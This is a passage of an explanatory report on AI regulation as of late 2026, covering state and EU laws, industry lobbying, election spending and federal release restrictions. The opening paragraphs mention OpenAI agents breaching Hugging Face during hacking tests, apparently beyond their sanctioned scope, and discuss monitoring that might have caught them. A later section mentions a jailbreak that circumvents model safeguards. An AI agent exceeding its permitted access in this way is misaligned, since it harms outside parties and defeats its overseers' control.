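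A law requiring tests before release would have missed the main model, since OpenAI did not intend to release it. Such a law could also have made an accident more likely, because it would require more hacking tests on more models. It would need to include rules for the laboratory, like those biologists have for handling dangerous viruses. For example, it could require live monitoring of every hacking test. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitoring after it knew what to look for.

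A power to block releases would not have prevented the break-in either, but a power to stop training and internal tests, which Amodei requested in November, could have. After the outage of 4 July, a regulator with that power might have refused to let the tests resume until OpenAI explained what its agents had been doing. To do so, the regulator would have needed to know about the outage and have staff who could recognize that an overloaded software system was a sign of a more serious problem.

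The same power would have changed little for Mythos in April, when Anthropic did not want a general release. It would have mattered more in June and July, when the government restricted the companies' models, because a statute could have given the companies a written standard to meet.

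## Laws already passed: how companies lobbied and what has followed

Three American states and the EU already have laws that set written standards for AI developers. AI companies lobbied over most of these laws. Their letters and donations are often a better guide to what they want than their executives' interviews, because a bill has a specific threshold, penalty and start date, and a company has to decide whether it can accept them.

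### The California bill that failed

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. It would have made companies run safety tests on models that cost more than $100 million to train (Brice, 2024, *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). The first version also required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, let the attorney general sue before any harm occurred, and created a state agency to supervise the work.

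In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators changed it. The company wanted the state to punish developers after a catastrophe instead of enforcing safety standards beforehand, and it objected to the new agency. Wiener accepted many of its changes. On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the new version was about halfway between the original and what it had proposed. It thought the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs, but was not certain. In 2026 the company asked for government power to block models, though two years earlier it had argued against enforcement before harm occurred. Amodei later explained his change of mind by saying that nobody had known at the time what to test for, which is at least consistent with the letter.

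OpenAI publicly opposed the bill the same week. According to ThePrint, the company argued that the federal government should regulate AI and that the bill would create an uncertain legal environment. Altman had already asked senators for federal licensing in May 2023. *SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, accepted that a federal law would be better but supported the state bill because Congress was unlikely to act soon. More than two years later, Congress has not passed such a law.

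Google and Meta also sent Wiener their concerns, and Meta said the bill threatened to make California unfavorable to AI development. Elon Musk, whose company xAI might have had to comply, wrote on X in late August that it was a tough call but the state should probably pass the bill.

Much of the opposition came from trade groups. R Street Institute's *Elon Musk, OpenAI, Anthropic differ on California’s AI safety bill* lists eight organizations that asked for a veto, including NetChoice, whose members included Google and Meta. They called the bill "fundamentally flawed and mistargeted". Lobbying through an association lets a company oppose a bill more bluntly than it would under its own name. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) accepted that government has an important role but called the bill's requirements "premature", a word Jensen Huang also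 used in 2026, and said they would duplicate federal efforts.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. According to *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* (Crouse, 2024), he argued that it could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might prove as dangerous. Taken at face value, this is an argument for a broader law, which the companies would have liked even less. But his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) opens with the fact that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. We can't tell from the message how much the industry's campaign influenced him.

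### The state laws that passed

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Senator Wiener used their report to write a new bill, SB 53. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* described it as the "watered-down successor" to SB 1047. The new bill left out the most controversial part of the old one, which would have made companies liable for catastrophic harm. Wiener's office said SB 53 codified voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. Those companies therefore gave up little by supporting it.

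Anthropic endorsed SB 53 as a "solid blueprint" in September 2025, though it still preferred a federal standard. AI News' *Anthropic backs California's AI safety bill SB 53* lists the Consumer Technology Association, Chamber of Progress and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz among the bill's opponents. OpenAI took a middle position, asking Newsom in August 2025 to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. Newsom signed the bill that September.

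New York's RAISE Act became weaker after legislators passed it. The version they passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. In December Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law. The final version dropped the ban on releasing such models and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke favorably of the result, while repeating that they wanted a federal law.

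Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which Anthropic supported and which adds outside audits.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties begin at $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish risk summaries; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
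| New York RAISE Act | The same two figures, plus $100 million in computing costs | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same two figures as California | Similar, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Any provider on the EU market; extra duties above 10^25 operations | Document the model and summarize its training data; above the threshold, also test it, reduce risks, secure it and report serious incidents | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

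### Europe's mixture of law and code

The EU came close to choosing self-governance. In November 2023, during the final negotiations over the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the models that underlie AI products. The French developer Mistral also lobbied for lighter rules. In 2022, OpenAI had urged EU officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk.

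The final Act contains binding duties, but a developer can show that it meets them by following the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with advice from companies and others. This arrangement is closer to co-regulation than to either side's original position. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk". Developers that sell in Europe therefore already have to deal with the cutoff that David Sacks attacked in October 2026, when he found it in a draft federal bill.

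OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code after it appeared in July 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta must still comply with the law and show in some other way that it does.

### Election spending by both camps

In 2026 the companies' owners and executives also tried to influence who would write the next laws. Most of their money went through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on an election if they do not coordinate with the candidate. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), from Campaign Legal Center, a group that wants tighter limits on political money, counted more than $180 million in gifts from AI developers and key individuals to super PACs and to nonprofits that need not name their donors.

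AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The larger network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem* also names the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale as donors.

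The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC on that side (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). Anthropic has given millions more to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that the nonprofit does not spend it on elections. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that the company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation raised vast sums.

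The main fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who ran in the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th District. An early advertisement against him said such laws would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules (WYSU, 2026). Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Estimates of the total vary, presumably because they count different groups and dates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts it at $21.3 million, or 42% of what the two networks spent in all the primaries, while *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives the higher figure in its title.

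Bores lost, although the side that supported him spent nearly twice as much. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought of the RAISE Act. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

The networks then became more cautious. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats, where a donation can earn goodwill but rarely changes the winner. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost, as did most Republicans either network backed. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) describes a further complaint, from a watchdog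 group, that Leading the Future broke disclosure rules by moving more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies.

Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. If the aim was to win particular seats, the results support him. But a large fund can also influence legislators it never targets, and election results don't measure that influence. The spending also fits the simplest version of capture theory poorly, because the industry was split, with one part spending heavily to defend a law that another part was attacking.

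### The dispute over preemption

Congress has considered overriding state AI laws several times. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reports that in July 2025 all but one Republican senator joined every Democrat in rejecting a ban on state AI regulation. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

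Colorado's law governs how companies use AI in decisions about people, such as hiring. It therefore regulates products and uses, which Huang prefers to regulating models. The lawsuit suggests that the industry would still object if regulation moved from models to products.

In June 2026 two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft bill that would impose federal duties on large AI developers and preempt some state laws (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Those developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. For three years, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models", in the words of Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

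The draft would have been stricter than the state laws on audits. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) says the draft required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, compared with once a year in Illinois and none in California. But it would have kept states from responding to new dangers until 2029 or later. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

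Companies would gain more from preemption where state laws differ more, and the state laws on frontier models are similar. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours, publishes one framework and hires an auditor each year will meet most of what all three states require. The "patchwork" complaint is stronger for companies that make chatbots or hiring software, because states have written many more kinds of rules for those products. A federal law limited to frontier models would do little to help those companies.

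### Washington delays two models

While Congress debated, the federal government restricted models without a new law. Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI security on 21 May 2026 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the delay followed calls from Sacks and technology leaders. The narrower order, signed on 2 June, invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* says agencies had until 1 August to work out the details. Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* reports that both the May and June texts ruled out mandatory licensing.

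Ten days after Trump signed, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. Its directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the United States or abroad. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The company complied by disabling both models for everyone, three days after launching Fable.

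Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. It said that with the jailbreak it had examined, the model found only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The company argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop all new releases. Officials did not publish their evidence, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

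In late June, the White House then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, the first such request before an American model's release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI shared the names of proposed customers, and officials gave feedback. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary but did not want the process to become the "long-term default", according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026).

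OpenAI also said the model had not reached the "critical" level for hacking set in its safety policy. The state laws mostly hold a company to its own framework, so if OpenAI's assessment was right, California had no reason under SB 53 to object to the release that the federal government delayed.

The delays were short. Commerce lifted its controls on 30 June after a review of national security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day, so Fable was unavailable to the public for about 19 days. The White House cleared GPT-5.6 in early July, and OpenAI scheduled the wider launch for 9 July, 13 days after the limited one (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch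 'strongest model yet' after delay*).

Critics from different camps disliked the process. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School called it "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, said it had "no consistent rules". Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that Sacks objected to the restrictions themselves, warning that the country was abandoning its strategy of winning the AI race through innovation "at our peril".

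In June 2026, American companies therefore faced tighter control over releases than California, New York or Illinois law imposes. The government could act within days, which Congress has not managed. Supporters of the restrictions could argue that the hacking risk, if real, justified a few weeks' delay.

### What the laws have changed so far

New York's law does not take effect until January 2027, and the Illinois audits begin a year later. For now, only California's law and the EU's rules can be examined for their effects. California's law has been in force since January 2026. The EU's rules have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2026.

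**Disclosures.** Large developers have published safety frameworks under SB 53, but most had already written one after the Seoul summit. The main change is that California can now punish a company for ignoring its framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied it, saying the passage applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Such disputes may make the law hard to enforce, because a regulator would have to decide what the company's wording meant before deciding whether the company had broken the law.

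Nobody outside government can yet count the incident reports that developers have filed in California. The law requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to publish an anonymized summary each year, starting in January 2027. Even then, a high number could reflect more honest reporting rather than more incidents.

The Hugging Face break-in has led to several investigations, mostly under older powers, as in California's suit. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September, ABC News reports. The European Commission's possible investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic would more directly test a law written for AI.

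No developer appears to have published an audited figure for its compliance costs. The Chamber of Commerce predicted in 2024 that SB 1047 would "stifle" American progress, but it represents businesses, and California never enforced the bill. Wiener's office, also an interested party, predicted that SB 53 would bring greater accountability. Researchers could compare companies just above and just below $500 million in revenue, but so few companies train such large models that the comparison might never be reliable.

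**Models withheld from Europe.** Companies have kept some AI products out of the EU. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which could handle images as well as text, in the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Apple delayed its AI features, citing competition law, and OpenAI's video generator Sora reached the EU more than two months after its American launch. These decisions all came before the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models applied, and Meta's main dispute with regulators at the time was about using personal data for training. They are evidence that European regulation as a whole delays some products, but weak evidence about the effect of the AI Act.

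The clearest case of a frontier model being unavailable to Europeans resulted from an American export order rather than European regulation. The order kept Fable 5 from every customer in Europe for about 19 days in June 2026.

### Whether the laws burden small developers

The American state laws mostly do not impose direct legal duties on small companies, because of their revenue and computing thresholds. AI News names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI as companies that SB 53 covers, and none of them is small.

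Startups say this exemption does not spare them, according to *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026). Frazier, who directs an AI law program at the University of Texas, thinks legislators should look at companies' experience instead of relying on the wording of a bill. That is fair, because a law can raise an exempt company's costs indirectly. A startup that builds on a large developer's model may face higher prices or stricter terms, and an investor may want proof that it could comply if it grew.

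But self-governance can create the same burdens. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. The company acknowledged that this had "real costs for us with customers". A small business that had promised its own clients stricter privacy would have had a problem, even though no state law imposed the rule.

The claim is stronger in Europe. The AI Act has no revenue threshold for general-purpose models, so even a small provider must document its model and summarize its training data, though the Act exempts many open-source models from some of these requirements. At the rate California's analysts used, training with 10^25 operations would cost about $10 million. A well-funded startup could afford that, and would then have the Act's heavier duties too.

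The claim would probably be strongest against a licensing system. Axios pointed out in July that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder. An exemption like California's would protect most of those startups and developers. So the evidence does not support the claim against the three state laws, gives it some support against the EU's law, and does not settle it for laws not yet passed.

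### Whether companies support the rules they ask for

The table compares how five developers responded to three specific texts. A dash means the company took no clear public position before the decision.

| Developer | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 | EU Code of Practice, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then leaned in favor | Supported | Signed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked for federal or EU compliance to count instead | Signed |
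| Google | Raised concerns | — | Signed |
| Meta | Raised concerns | — | Refused |
| xAI | Musk leaned in favor | — | Signed the safety chapter only |

Anthropic has the best record. It supported all three state laws that passed, and both the company and its chief executive put money behind the same cause. However, those laws largely required what it was already doing. SB 1047 was the only bill that would have gone well beyond existing practice, and Anthropic asked legislators to weaken the bill's enforcement before cautiously supporting it. In June 2026, Anthropic objected when the government blocked its model, though it had asked for the government to have such a power.

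Anthropic's complaint was fairly specific, though a critic could call it hypocritical. The company repeated that government should be able to block unsafe models through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear", and said the directive had followed no such process. This is consistent with its earlier position, but any company would say the same about an order it disliked. Its response to a block under a law it had supported would be a better test.

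OpenAI's record is harder to reconcile with its chief executive's words. Altman asked for licensing in 2023, but his company opposed a much milder state bill in 2024. Its preference for federal law explains some of this, and OpenAI did sign the EU's Code and speak favorably of the final RAISE Act. Meanwhile, Brockman, its president, was helping to fund a campaign against one of the legislators who wrote that act. He gave the money personally, and an executive may hold different views from the company. But in November 2026 he and Altman jointly proposed limits on how capable AI may become. Legislators could reasonably ask him whether he would still fund opponents of a bill that put such limits into law.

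Musk leaned towards supporting SB 1047 when most of the industry opposed it, which counts in his favor. His company has since challenged Colorado's law in court and signed only part of the EU's Code. Google and Meta did not ask for a binding law on frontier models in these years, so their caution does not contradict any earlier request.

On this evidence, companies that ask for regulation tend to support a bill when it resembles their existing practice, and to seek changes or another venue when it adds liability or a regulator with real power. Five developers and three legislative texts are a small sample, and executives' views have shifted since 2025. No American bill that includes a power to block models has yet reached a vote, so the leaders who proposed such a power in 2026 have not had to show whether they would accept the details.

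### Federal legislation in December 2026

In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would require developers of the most advanced AI models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

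The negotiators were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had published no text by mid-September, and they disagreed mainly over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. Cruz said his concern was catastrophic biological and nuclear threats, a focus that would leave out some of the loss-of-control risks that worry Amodei.

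Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow. In mid-October, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark was still asking for "robust" legislation, saying that the government regulates his children's toys more than it regulates superintelligence (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Co-Founder Renews Call For Robust Regulation of Frontier AI*, 2026).

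None of the proposed binding laws on frontier models had passed by early December. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator and former technology executive, explained in September why he expected delay: "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Any bill still pending when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats, who have pressed for stronger rules, will then control both houses. Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house.
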